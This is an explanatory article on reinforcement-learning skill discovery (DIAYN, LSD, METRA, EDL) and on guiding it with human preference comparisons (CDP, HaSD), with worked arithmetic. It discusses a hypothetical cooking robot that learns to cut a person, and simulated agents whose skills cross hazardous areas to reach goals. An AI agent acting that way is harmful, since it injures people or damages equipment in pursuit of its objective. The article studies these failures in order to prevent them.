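# Using human preferences to control the diversity of learned agent behaviours, and the risk of narrowing exploration

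## How an agent learns many behaviours without a task reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Normally an engineer writes the reward for one task, and the agent learns that task. In skill discovery, there is no task reward. The agent practises on its own and learns a set of distinct behaviours, some of which may be useful for later tasks. Nothing in this procedure separates useful behaviours from pointless or dangerous ones, so several research groups have added human judgement through comparisons, labels, demonstrations or written instructions, an approach called guided skill discovery. However, an agent that practises only what people marked as good may never find behaviours that nobody thought to mark. Most of the evidence on the benefit and the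 risk comes from simulated robots, usually with a hand-written formula in place of a human judge.

### States, actions and skills

A small robot with one arm stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. The robot's *state* is the input its program receives at a given moment, here its position on the floor and the angles of its arm joints. An *action* is the next set of motor commands. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

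To represent different *skills*, the policy takes a code z as an extra input and becomes π(a|s,z). The program draws z at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The robot might drive into the kitchen with one code and into the bedroom with another. A single neural network holds all the skills, and the code selects among them. The code can be an item from a short list or a vector of continuous numbers.

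*Variational intrinsic control*, an early method, looked for behaviours with distinguishable outcomes. Skills usually serve as building blocks. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent first learns skills without any task, then trains a controller whose "actions" are those skills. The controller therefore cannot choose a skill that the agent failed to find in the first stage.

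### Mutual information and the DIAYN reward

To learn *different* behaviours, an agent needs a number that rises as its skills grow more different. The early methods use mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one quantity by seeing another. It builds on entropy, H, the amount of uncertainty in a quantity. A fair draw among four codes has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle it. The mutual information between states S and codes Z has two equivalent forms:

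I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the code that remains once the state is known. H(Z) − H(Z|S) is therefore large when there are many codes and the code can be inferred from the state. H(S) − H(S|Z) is large when the skills together reach many states but each skill by itself is predictable. The two expressions are equal, but they suggest different algorithms. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) builds on the second.

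Suppose the robot has four equally likely codes, each code sends it to a different room, and S records only the final room. H(Z) is 2 bits and H(Z|S) is zero, since the room identifies the code, so the score is 2 bits. Calculating the score as H(S) − H(S|Z) gives the same result, because the final room is uncertain by 2 bits before the code is known and certain afterwards. If two of the codes led to the same room, the robot would end up there half the time, and an observer could not tell which of the two codes it had used. H(Z|S) would then be half a bit, and the score would drop to 1.5 bits.

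Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this quantity into a reward that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. Their method goes by the paper's initials, DIAYN. Written out, H(Z) − H(Z|S) is the average of log p(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z|s) is the true probability of code z given state s. Computing that probability exactly would mean summing over all states and skills, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to guess the code from the state. Putting the guess in place of the true probability gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the reward at each step is

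r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

In the hall with four codes, the robot earns no reward when the discriminator gives the correct code a probability of one quarter, which is no better than chance. It earns 1 bit when that probability is one half and 2 bits when it is one. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator gets better at identifying codes, and the policy moves towards states where the code is easy to identify. The training is cooperative because both networks do better when the code is identified correctly.

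DIAYN also keeps p(z) uniform and adds a bonus for random action within each skill. It keeps p(z) uniform because when Eysenbach and colleagues ran variational intrinsic control, which learns p(z), the method soon sampled only a handful of skills and the rest stopped improving. The bonus is meant to push skills further apart. A skill that acts randomly can stay recognisable only if it visits states far from those of other skills, since otherwise its random actions would take it into their states.

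The results drew attention because no one had specified any of the behaviours. In an empty two-dimensional box, six skills spread out from the centre. A simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running body, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. On several standard benchmarks, one of the skills happened to solve the task.

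### Why distinct skills can stay in one place

The same robot could instead learn four skills in which it stays in the hall and holds its elbow at 10, 11, 12 or 13 degrees, depending on the code. If the joint sensor is accurate, the elbow angle identifies the code perfectly, so H(Z|S) is again zero and the mutual information score is 2 bits, the same as for the four rooms.

This follows from the definition of mutual information, which depends only on which states go with which codes and does not change when the scale of the states is stretched or shrunk. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They used the bonus for random action to address this.

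In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) argue that because many sets of skills maximise DIAYN's objective, training will settle on the easiest to learn, and holding a pose is easier than learning to walk. When they ran DIAYN on Ant, a simulated four-legged body, it learned to take up various postures without travelling. Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) had reported ants that jumped and walked in curves. The findings need not conflict, since the 2018 experiments drew skill codes from a list and the 2022 comparison used continuous codes. Park and colleagues also note that earlier work, including DIAYN, sometimes restricted the discriminator to the body's x-y coordinates, which forces skills to differ in where they go.

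Because this shortcut counts only differences in position, the agent has no reason to learn behaviours that differ in other ways. This is a small case of *narrowing*, in which someone specifies what kind of variety they want and the agent misses behaviours it would otherwise have found.

Researchers therefore need to measure both diversity and coverage. Diversity is how far the skills differ from one another by a stated measure, such as mutual information. Coverage is how much of the state space the skills visit together. Researchers usually measure coverage by dividing the floor into a grid and counting the cells the skills visit. Park and colleagues sampled 200 trajectories, counted the 1×1 cells that at least one trajectory touched, and averaged the count over eight training runs. In the hall, the four-room skills occupy at least four cells and the four-angle skills occupy one, although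 both sets have 2 bits of mutual information.

Coverage also misses some differences in behaviour. If it is measured by counting the cells of a floor grid that the agent visits, a long walk raises the count but a somersault on the spot does not. The count also depends on which trajectories are included. Counting every trajectory from training includes places the agent reached once by chance and may be unable to reach again. Counting only those of the finished skills limits the measure to what the agent can now do on request.

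High diversity also does not guarantee that an agent learns about its environment. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a five-state world whose rules contain one unknown bit. One action at the start reveals the bit, and the others lead to unrelated observations. Every set of skills that maximises the DIAYN objective in this world reveals the bit with probability at most one half, because skills can be fully distinguished by states that carry no information about the world. The proof shows that an agent can fail to gather knowledge even when it optimises the objective perfectly, but it covers only exact optima in a purpose-built world, so it does not establish how often trained agents fail in this way.

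### Rewarding distance: LSD and METRA

The natural repair is to pay for the size of a difference. Park and colleagues did so in a method they call Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, or LSD. They start from a version of the mutual information objective in which a learned function φ maps each state to a point in the same space as the codes. With a discriminator of the simplest Gaussian form, the reward for a trajectory from s₀ to s_T splits, up to a constant, into

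(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The dot product grows when the robot's displacement, as φ represents it, points in the direction of the code. The squared term penalises long displacements, so the whole expression peaks when the displacement equals z exactly, and travelling beyond that point loses reward. LSD deletes the squared term. What remains can be paid out step by step, with s′ the state that follows s:

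r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The step rewards add up to the reward for the whole trip, because all the intermediate points cancel.

Left alone, this reward would be worthless. The network could raise it without limit by making the values of φ larger while the robot stood still. LSD therefore forbids φ to stretch distances: for any two states x and y, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ may not exceed ‖x − y‖. With a code of length 1, a trajectory can then earn no more than the distance between its first and last states. A robot that bends its elbow by 0.05 radians collects at most 0.05, and a robot that drives 5 metres into a room can collect 5. The only way to a high total is to move. (Comparing radians with metres is arbitrary, of course, and in their locomotion experiments Park and colleagues rescale the state variables to soften the effect.)

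The direction of the code keeps the skills distinct. If the codes average to zero and every skill takes the agent to the same room, the gains under some codes cancel the losses under the others, so the average reward is zero. Park and colleagues show that if the codes do not average to zero, an agent could learn one far-reaching behaviour, repeat it under every code and still collect reward.

On Ant, LSD's skills travelled far from the start in almost every direction and covered more ground than those of all the competing methods, including those given x-y coordinates as a hint. A single run on Ant produced five ways of walking, six of rotating, three poses and two flips when LSD used sixteen discrete codes instead of continuous ones.

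LSD measures straight-line distance in the space of state variables. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) points out that this distance treats all the variables alike. A robot arm beside a movable object can cover plenty of distance by waving its gripper, so it never learns to move the object. The measure makes even less sense for camera images, where a moving shadow can change thousands of pixels.

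*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces straight-line distance with *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It keeps LSD's reward formula, but now φ may change by at most 1 between neighbouring states. Over a path of k steps, φ can change by at most k, so the distance between two states under φ is never greater than the number of steps in the shortest path between them. If the new elbow angle is 2 steps away and the far room is 60, the robot can earn at most 2 for reaching the angle and up to 60 for reaching the room, whether it senses joint angles or sees through a camera.

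Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods in five simulated environments. METRA had the best coverage in most of them, and it was the only method that learned to make a four-legged body and a humanoid move around using only camera images. These benchmarks favour locomotion, and Park and colleagues say they did not test other kinds of environment, such as Atari games.

METRA also favours some kinds of variety over others. Its code has few dimensions, and φ uses them for whatever lies furthest apart in time. With a two-dimensional code on Ant, φ tracks the x-y position and leaves out particular leg poses. Larger sets of separate codes recover some of the other behaviours, including backflips and static postures. According to the METRA paper, the choice of distance determines the order of priority in which behaviours are learned. Whoever chooses the distance therefore decides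 what counts as different before any human preference is used.

### Which methods are in use in 2026

The criticism of DIAYN is now widely accepted, and most new work starts from the distance-maximising family. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats the criticism that maximising mutual information can end in static behaviour. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds directly on distance maximisation and lists versions that measure distance in time, in how hard a change is to control, and in language. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) builds on METRA's objective, treats METRA and a successor, Contrastive Successor Features, as the state of the art, and keeps DIAYN as a baseline. Contrastive Successor Features also makes the two families harder to separate, because its developers derived it by analysing METRA in terms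 of mutual information.

The older DIAYN reward is still used when the aim is a small set of clearly separate skills. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) uses both DIAYN and METRA to fill a library of skills. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses DIAYN to model the behaviour of fruit flies, and finds that DIAYN accounts for the behavioural and neural data better than the other drives tested. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine a DIAYN-type reward with a reward for winning a simple game, so that a person can later steer the robot with five or six buttons. They added the game because, on complex bodies, rewarding distinctness alone can produce skills that are easy to tell apart but hard to interpret or reuse.

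Park and colleagues conclude that coverage is necessary for reusable skills but not enough. When they moved a METRA-trained agent's starting point, the same skill code no longer produced the same path. They also found that a code's meaning drifts during training, so old recordings carry outdated labels.

### Learning what people prefer from comparisons

None of these rewards contains any information about what people want. The usual way to supply it is to show a person two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. Hussonnois and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues with extending this method to complex tasks. The method is attractive because people can often compare two clips even when they could not write down a formula for good behaviour.

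A preference model turns the answers into a reward function r̂, usually a neural network that assigns a number to each step. The link between numbers and answers is the Bradley–Terry model. Add up the estimated rewards over each segment and call the sums R₁ and R₂. The probability that the person prefers the first segment is then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For sums of 3 and 2 this gives e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 102 give the same answer. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal sums give 50%. The model allows for a judge who is sometimes inconsistent, more often when the two sums are close.

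Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the answers people gave. If the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will pick the first segment and the person does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks the other segment, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction is larger.

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot fix where zero reward lies, so they can rank behaviours without showing whether any of them is acceptable in itself. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every step, for example, raises two ten-step segments by 5 each, which leaves the difference between them and every predicted answer unchanged. The constant does matter when the lengths differ. If the segment worth 3 has ten steps and the segment worth 2 has twelve, adding 0.5 per step brings both to 8, and the predicted probability of choosing the first falls from 73% to 50%.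 Sorting states into good and bad therefore requires a separately chosen dividing line, as with a *preferred region*.

A single comparison also depends only on each segment's total reward, and different step rewards can add up to the same total. A segment worth 3 might contain three steps worth 1 each or a single step worth 3. Only further comparisons, between segments that share some steps and differ in others, can show which step the person liked. If the agent has produced no such segments, the network's estimate of the step rewards is an extrapolation.

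### The robot with the kitchen knife

Hussonnois and colleagues illustrate the need for this information with a cooking robot that sets out to learn diverse skills with a kitchen knife. One skill it might learn is harming a person. This could happen even if its sensors work properly, because without context the robot treats every part of the environment as equally useful for telling skills apart.

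The arithmetic from the hall example also applies here. If the robot's four codes make it cut bread, a carrot, a power cable and the cook's hand, the results are easy to distinguish, and the set scores 2 bits. Four careful ways of slicing bread also score 2 bits. A distance-maximising reward does not help, because it depends on how many steps away the cook is standing, not on what the knife does when it gets there.

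The knife example is a thought experiment, and Hussonnois and colleagues ran their tests in two-dimensional navigation and on simulated bodies. Yang, Moerland and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in simulation in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025), where a cheetah trained with METRA learns to flip and roll, motions that could damage a real robot.

Choosing the relevant variables by hand removes only some of these behaviours. For example, a robot that may vary only the position of its knife can still move the knife towards the cook. Expert demonstrations provide more context, but they are hard to obtain in large numbers, and Hussonnois and colleagues expect that having only a few will limit the variety of what the agent learns. Comparisons require less work from people, because someone who sees the knife move towards the cook in one clip and towards the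 bread in another can prefer the second without having listed the danger beforehand. However, the robot has to produce the dangerous movement before anyone can object to it, which is much less acceptable in a real kitchen than in a simulator.

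## Restricting diversity to a preferred region of states

Hussonnois and colleagues proposed Controlled Diversity with Preference, or CDP, to address the problem of the cooking robot. The method trains a preference model on a person's comparisons, uses it to pick out the best of the states the agent has visited, and requires the skills to differ from one another only within this *preferred region*. Suppose a person watching the robot in the hall consistently prefers clips in which it enters the kitchen. Without guidance, the four codes might lead to four rooms, but with CDP all four should lead into the kitchen, perhaps one to the sink and another to the table.

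Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, had already used preferences to select skills, but from recordings. They mixed 601 expert recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen with 601 recordings of random movement, and trained a classifier on labels for about a tenth of them. They then weighted each recording by its classifier score when extracting skills. An agent with the weighted skills solved most of six kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave, while an agent with unweighted skills solved none. However, the labels came from a program rather than people, and expert movement is easy to tell from random movement. Selecting from fixed recordings can only remove behaviours, whereas a CDP agent receives preferences while it is still practising, so they affect what it tries next.

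### Choosing the states before learning the skills

CDP takes its overall plan from Explore-Discover-Learn (EDL). In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) traced poor coverage to how rewards like DIAYN's score states the agent has never visited. With N equally likely skills, a familiar state that identifies the skill perfectly earns log N. The discriminator has no data about a new state, so Campos and colleagues assume it gives every skill a probability of 1/N, which makes the reward log(1/N) + log N = 0. With ten skills, the agent can earn 3.3 bits in familiar states but nothing in new ones.

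Real networks extrapolate, so they can assign a high reward to some states the agent has never seen. But the failure still occurred in a maze with narrow passages, where most of the skills learned with such rewards visited different parts of the starting room, and together they went no further than an untrained policy.

EDL avoids this by working in three stages. The program first gathers a sample of states by exploring, using an existing dataset or querying an *oracle*, a piece of code with direct access to every valid state. It then divides the sample among the skill codes. Finally, the policy learns to reach the states assigned to each code. The sample stays fixed during the last two stages, so the agent cannot improve its score by returning to familiar states.

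To divide the sample, EDL uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, a pair of networks with a short list of codes between them. The encoder assigns each state to a code, and the decoder, q(s|z), tries to reconstruct the state from the code alone. Because each code stands for many states, the reconstruction error is smallest when each code covers a compact cluster. With eight codes on an empty floor, each code covers one patch, and the decoder gives the highest probability to the patch's centre. Hussonnois and colleagues call this decoder a discriminator, although it predicts the state from the code, the reverse of what DIAYN's discriminator does.

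The policy then trains on a single reward:

r = log q(s|z)

The mutual information between states and skills can be written as H(S) − H(S|Z). In DIAYN, both terms depend on where the agent goes. EDL fixes the sample of states, which makes H(S) constant, so the policy can only reduce H(S|Z) by making each skill go predictably to its own states. The decoder's estimate of how well a state fits a skill's code is the only reward the policy needs.

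Campos and colleagues assume that the states of each code scatter around its centre in a bell curve. Up to a constant, the reward is then −d²/(2σ²), where d is the straight-line distance to the centre and σ is the width of the curve. With a width of 1 metre, a robot loses 0.5 when it is 1 metre from the centre and 4.5 when it is 3 metres away, so from any point its reward rises as it moves towards the centre. If the reward depended instead on whether the encoder assigned a state to the right code, it would be the same everywhere inside the code's patch of states and zero outside. It would then neither guide the agent to the patch nor penalise it for wandering once inside.

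Straight-line distance works poorly where there are walls. In the maze with narrow passages, policies got stuck close to their targets but on the wrong side of a wall, and Campos and colleagues needed an additional training technique to free them. They also needed an oracle because their exploration method could not cover the maze. Neither problem arises in the open room that Hussonnois and colleagues later used.

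The sample of states determines where the skills will go. When Campos and colleagues sampled states only from the right-hand side of a tree-shaped maze, all the agent's skills went to that side. CDP applies the same principle, but estimates the region from comparisons, so people don't have to draw it by hand.

### Exploring towards a target

For the exploration stage, CDP adapts State Marginal Matching, or SMM. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, start from a target distribution p\*(s), which sets the share of its time that the agent should spend in each state. If ρ(s) is the share it actually spends there, the reward is

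r = log p\*(s) − log ρ(s)

If a state has a target of 10%, the agent receives a reward of 1 bit for visiting it when it has spent only 5% of its time there, and −1 bit when it has spent 20%. When the agent's visits match the target, the reward is zero everywhere. Without the second term, the agent would go to the state with the highest target and stay there.

Because ρ is unknown, SMM trains another network to estimate it. The difficulty is that changing the policy also changes the reward. In a small grid world, the policy and the density estimate kept shifting between the left and right halves, each in response to the other. Lee and colleagues prevented this by averaging over the whole history of training.

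Lee and colleagues also describe a version with several skills. It adds DIAYN's reward, which encourages each skill to explore a different part of the target.

"Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching" (SMM) suggests giving dangerous states a low probability in the target distribution, or learning that distribution from human preferences. In one simulated test, the target was written by hand and gave little weight to states in which a block had fallen off a table. With SMM, a real three-fingered robot hand also turned a knob through a wider range of angles than it did with a standard learning algorithm. That test used a uniform target and no preferences, so it supports the exploration method on real hardware but doesn't test human guidance.

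### How comparisons define the region

In CDP, the preference model assigns an estimated reward r̂(s) to each state, and the program rescales these estimates to lie between 0 and 1. The preferred region Ŝ contains every visited state whose rescaled estimate is at least β:

Ŝ = {visited states s for which r̂(s) ≥ β}

The number β is the *region threshold*. The region includes most of the states the agent has seen when β is low, but only those with the best estimates when β is high. Hussonnois and colleagues first define the region over all possible states, but their algorithm can select only from stored experience, so the region cannot include a state the agent has never reached, even if people would prefer it.

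The rescaling removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined, but it makes the threshold a relative standard. Hussonnois and colleagues do not specify how they rescale. If the scale runs from the worst visited state to the best, the best visited state always scores 1 and so falls in the preferred region. For example, if a cooking robot has so far cut only a power cable and a tablecloth, cutting one of them will count as preferred.

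Finding one very bad state can also change which other states pass the threshold. Suppose three states have estimated rewards of 2, 4 and 6. Rescaled from worst to best, these become 0, 0.5 and 1, and only the last passes a threshold of 0.6. If the agent then finds a state with an estimated reward of −10, the original three become 0.75, 0.875 and 1, and all of them pass. The threshold therefore does not provide an absolute standard, which the comparisons also lack.

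### The training loop and its reward

CDP repeats four steps:

1. The program draws pairs of segments from stored experience, a person chooses between them, and the program updates the preference model.
2. The program applies the new model to the stored states and keeps those that reach the threshold.
3. It trains the autoencoder on the selected states, which divides the preferred region among the skill codes.
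4. The agent explores with codes drawn at random and stores what it encounters, including the segments for the next comparisons.

The loop is necessary because early experience covers little of the environment, so the first estimate of the region is likely to be poor. As the agent explores towards its current estimate, it produces more clips from that region, and further answers improve the model there. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that this makes better use of each question, but they report no experiment that varies the number of questions. More recently, *COLLIE* has objected that training a separate guidance model from scratch can be ineffective when human feedback is sparse.

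During exploration, the reward for skill z in state s is

r = r̂(s) − log ρ_z(s) + log q(s|z)

The first term is the preference reward, which replaces log p\* in SMM and draws the agent towards states that people are expected to like. The second term is larger in states that the skill has seldom visited, so it keeps the agent exploring. The third term measures how well the state matches the skill, and is highest near the centre of the patch that the autoencoder assigned to the code. The autoencoder was trained only on preferred states, so these patches lie in or around the preferred region.

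Replacing log p\* with r̂ sets a target under which the agent visits each state in proportion to exp(r̂). Lee and colleagues treat reward the same way in their experiments. If r̂ lies between 0 and 1, exp(r̂) lies between 1 and about 2.7, so the agent would visit the best state less than three times as often as the worst. On that scale, the preference term alone would only weakly steer the agent toward preferred states.

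Suppose a skill's patch lies in one corner of a room. A cell near the centre of the patch has a preference reward of 0.9, receives 1% of the skill's visits and lies 1 unit from the centre. A cell across the room has a preference reward of 0.1, receives 0.1% of the visits and lies 4 units from the centre. With natural logarithms and a bell curve of width 1, leaving out the constant, the total reward is 0.9 + 4.6 − 0.5 = 5.0 for the near cell and 0.1 + 6.9 − 8.0 = −1.0 for the far cell. Without the third term, the match term, the totals would be 5.5 and 7.0, and the agent would have more reason to cross the room.

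When exploration ends, CDP trains the final skills as EDL does, with log q(s|z) as the only reward. The preferences have already determined which states the autoencoder learned from, so the reward does not need to include them again. A bonus for rarely visited states would also interfere with training, since a finished skill should go reliably to its own region of states. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) later pointed out that a skill can reach a safe goal by an unsafe path, because this final reward does not depend on whether people like the states along the way.

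### How the size of the region limits diversity

A smaller region limits how much skills can differ, as measured by the mutual information I(S;Z) between the agent's state S and its skill Z. In a room of 100 equal cells, where S is the cell the agent occupies, I(S;Z) cannot exceed the entropy H(S), which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of cells. The maximum is therefore log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, for the whole room, about 4.6 bits for a preferred region of 25 cells, and 2 bits for a region of 4 cells.

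The number of skills also limits the score. Eight equally likely codes have an entropy of 3 bits, so eight skills can never score more than 3 bits, however large the room is. In the full room, four of the skills could cover 12 cells each and the other four 13 each, with no overlap. An observer could then always identify the skill from the cell, and the score would be 3 bits. In a region of 25 cells, seven skills could cover 3 cells each and the eighth could cover 4. The score would still be 3 bits, although the skills would cover only a quarter of the room.

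| Cells in the region | Limit set by the region | Highest score for eight skills | Largest share of the room covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 3 bits | 100% |
| 25 | 4.6 bits | 3 bits | 25% |
| 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 8% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4% |

The coverage column counts only the cells that the skills occupy inside the region, not those they cross to reach it. Coverage falls as soon as the region shrinks, but the diversity score does not change until fewer than eight cells remain. With four cells, two skills have to share each cell, and an observer can only guess between them. Mutual information is the same in the first three rows, even though the skills in the third have lost 92 of the 100 cells.

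With continuous coordinates and a precise sensor, the score is even less useful for detecting narrowed exploration, because any number of distinguishable skills can fit into a small area, as with the elbow angles in the hall.

Restricting skills to a smaller region also makes them more precise. If a later task requires reaching a particular cell among the 25 preferred ones, skills that cover 3 or 4 cells each will get the agent closer than skills that cover a dozen. The restriction is worthwhile if later tasks fall within the region, but the agent will have no suitable skill for tasks outside it.

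### Tests in an empty room

In all of CDP's experiments, a hand-written reward formula either answered the comparisons or replaced the preference model, and the environments contained nothing the agent could harm. The experiments therefore test whether CDP can direct variety towards a chosen place or kind of movement, but not whether it can prevent harmful behaviour. *A Toolkit for Encouraging Safe Diversity in Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, 2023), a short outline of the author's doctoral research, states that limiting discovery to preferred regions can ensure that the method does not promote undesirable skills. This assumes that the preferred regions contain only desirable behaviour, which CDP's experiments could not check.

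The simplest environment is a walled two-dimensional room. The agent starts in the middle, receives only its coordinates, and moves for 100 steps. The formula gives a higher reward the closer the agent is to a goal in the top right corner.

In the first test, Hussonnois and colleagues assumed the agent had already covered the whole room and knew the true reward. EDL spread its skills evenly across the floor, while CDP placed all its patches in the top right corner, and the trained skills went there. This confirms that a correct region produces skills in the right place. The test does not show whether an agent could find the region itself, because the coverage and reward were both given.

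The second test removed both assumptions. Hussonnois and colleagues compared CDP with plain SMM and with a version of SMM that included the same learned preference reward. CDP achieved the highest average return under the true formula and visited the corner more often, especially late in training. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with plain SMM is unfair because that method had no information about the goal. The other comparison is more useful because both agents had the preference term, so CDP's advantage must come from estimating a region and assigning skills to patches inside it. SMM with the preference term still spread its later visits fairly evenly around the room, as one would expect if that term has only a weak effect.

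However, the return measures how close the agent stays to the goal, so eight identical skills that stayed at the goal would achieve an excellent return. Hussonnois and colleagues also show maps of the visited states, but for this comparison they do not report how many cells were occupied or how distinct the skills were. The result is good evidence that CDP directs exploration better, but it gives much less information about how much variety remains inside the region.

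### Deciding in which respects skills should differ

In the empty room, the state consists of two coordinates, so two skills can differ only in position. A simulated robot's state also includes joint angles and speeds. Hussonnois and colleagues note that skills distinguished using all of these variables often settle into static poses, as DIAYN's did. Restricting the region does not solve this, because a small region can still contain many poses.

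The solution reuses the preference model, which needs no training beyond what CDP already does. This model is a neural network that processes a state s in layers. Its last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, f(s), and its output layer, h, calculates the reward from them, so r̂(s) = h(f(s)). CDP can train the autoencoder on f(s) instead of s, which changes the match term to log q(f(s)|z). Two states with different leg angles then count as different only if the preference model represents them differently. The idea is that a network trained to predict human choices will represent the features that matter to people.

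Hussonnois and colleagues tested this on the simulated half-cheetah. They multiplied the usual reward for running forwards by −1, so that the simulated judge preferred running backwards. When the autoencoder used the full state, the cheetah learned no relevant skills. With the hidden layer, it learned to run backwards at various speeds. These skills resembled those it learned when an engineer set velocity as the feature for distinguishing skills. The researchers also repeated the room experiment with the hidden layer, and the skills again led to the preferred corner, although along noisier paths.

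The cheetah experiment shows that the hidden layer can replace an engineer's choice of features in at least one favourable case. The labels came from a formula for backward movement, so the network had to represent that movement to predict them. A person watching the cheetah might also care about its posture or how often it falls. No experiment shows what the layer would represent if the judgements mixed several concerns.

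Besides the region's limit on where skills may go, using the hidden layer can limit which differences between them count. Training rewards the network for keeping features that help predict people's answers, but not for keeping others. If the answers depend only on speed, a gallop and a series of hops at the same speed may look almost identical in the layer, and CDP would gain little by learning both. *Leveraging Human Feedback For Semantically-relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) describes preference-based methods as poorly suited to collections of skills that include running, jumping and walking, and as inefficient in their use of feedback.

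Hussonnois had noted in his doctoral outline that methods that reward distance typically find skills that travel in one direction, and never discover movements in circles or zigzags. He added that the useful differences between skills depend on the later task. Locomotion may need skills that travel to different places, while a robot that handles objects needs skills that do different things to the objects. He suggested learning diversity objectives from people because designing a new one for each kind of task would be difficult.

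### Choosing the threshold

In the last experiments, Hussonnois and colleagues vary the threshold β, setting it to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the room with full coverage and a known reward. The patches could lie far from the goal when the threshold was low but gathered around it when the threshold was high, as expected from the definition of the region.

In the half-cheetah environment, Hussonnois and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and measured how much average speed varied between skills. It varied most at 0.5 and fairly little at both 0.3 and 0.9. At 0.3, the skills covered only short distances, which Hussonnois and colleagues say is because short distances are easier to learn. At 0.9, the skills covered long distances but had similar speeds.

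A larger region therefore did not always produce more diverse skills. In the 100-cell room example, the size of the region sets an upper limit on diversity, but the agent reaches that limit only if it can learn to occupy every patch. At a threshold of 0.3, the half-cheetah had a wide range of speeds available but used only a small part of it. For the same reason, lowering the threshold may not restore the variety that a high threshold removed.

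Hussonnois and colleagues recommend 0.5 for a more even spread of skills and a higher value for more task-relevant skills. They compared three settings on one simulated body, so the best value could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and it could change with the preference model or rescaling method. The spread of speeds also measures only the kind of variety that the simulated preference was about.

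Trying several thresholds takes little time when a formula answers the questions, but it may take a lot when a person does. The threshold affects the patches, which affect where the agent explores and therefore which clips the person sees. The program can apply a new threshold to old recordings, but it cannot recover the clips the agent would have produced under that threshold.

CDP also keeps the same threshold in every situation. Hussonnois points out that the right amount of variety can depend on the circumstances. For example, an agent that crosses a road unpredictably may confuse others and cause an accident, even if each way of crossing would be acceptable by itself. He proposed a higher-level controller that would adjust the weight of the diversity reward as the situation changed. The controller would need to measure how distinct the agent's skills can be starting from its current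 state, and he suggested estimating this from each skill's expected diversity reward from that state.

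## Weighing diversity against preferences over whole trajectories

A skill learned with CDP can reach an outcome people like in a way they dislike. Hussonnois and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. They found the same problem when they tested CDP in a simulated circular room with four hazardous areas. CDP selected safe places as goals, but some of its skills crossed the hazards on the way.

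CDP's final reward makes this likely, because the robot collects more reward by arriving sooner. If the direct route to the kitchen table crosses broken glass, the robot collects more by walking over it than by going around. Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), which the same researchers published in 2025, instead applies the preference model to every step, so the reward depends on the route as well as the destination.

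### Adding the two rewards

When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′ under skill code z, HaSD pays

r = α·r̂(s,a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The first part is the preference model's estimate r̂ multiplied by the *preference weight* α. The second part is the diversity reward from LSD, which is higher when the agent travels in the direction of the code.

Suppose the robot can reach a room 5 metres away either directly, with four steps on broken glass, or by a detour that avoids the glass. If we ignore the learning algorithm's slight discounting of later rewards, the diversity reward adds up to at most 5 on both routes, because it depends only on where the robot starts and ends. If the preference model gives −1 for each step on glass and 0 elsewhere, then with α = 0.2 the robot earns at most 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 on the direct route and 5 on the detour.

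HaSD discourages stepping on the glass but does not forbid it. If the robot could get 1 metre further only by taking four steps on glass, it would gain 1 and lose 0.8, so it would still cross. With α = 0.5, it would lose 2 and stay off the glass.

HaSD sets α to zero for an opening phase because an untrained agent moves incoherently, and the preference model learns very little from comparing two clips of incoherent movement. During this phase, the agent has no incentive to avoid hazards. In the circular room, the agent practised for 30,000 steps before the first comparison. Ten rounds of 128 comparisons followed, with each comparison between two segments of 25 steps.

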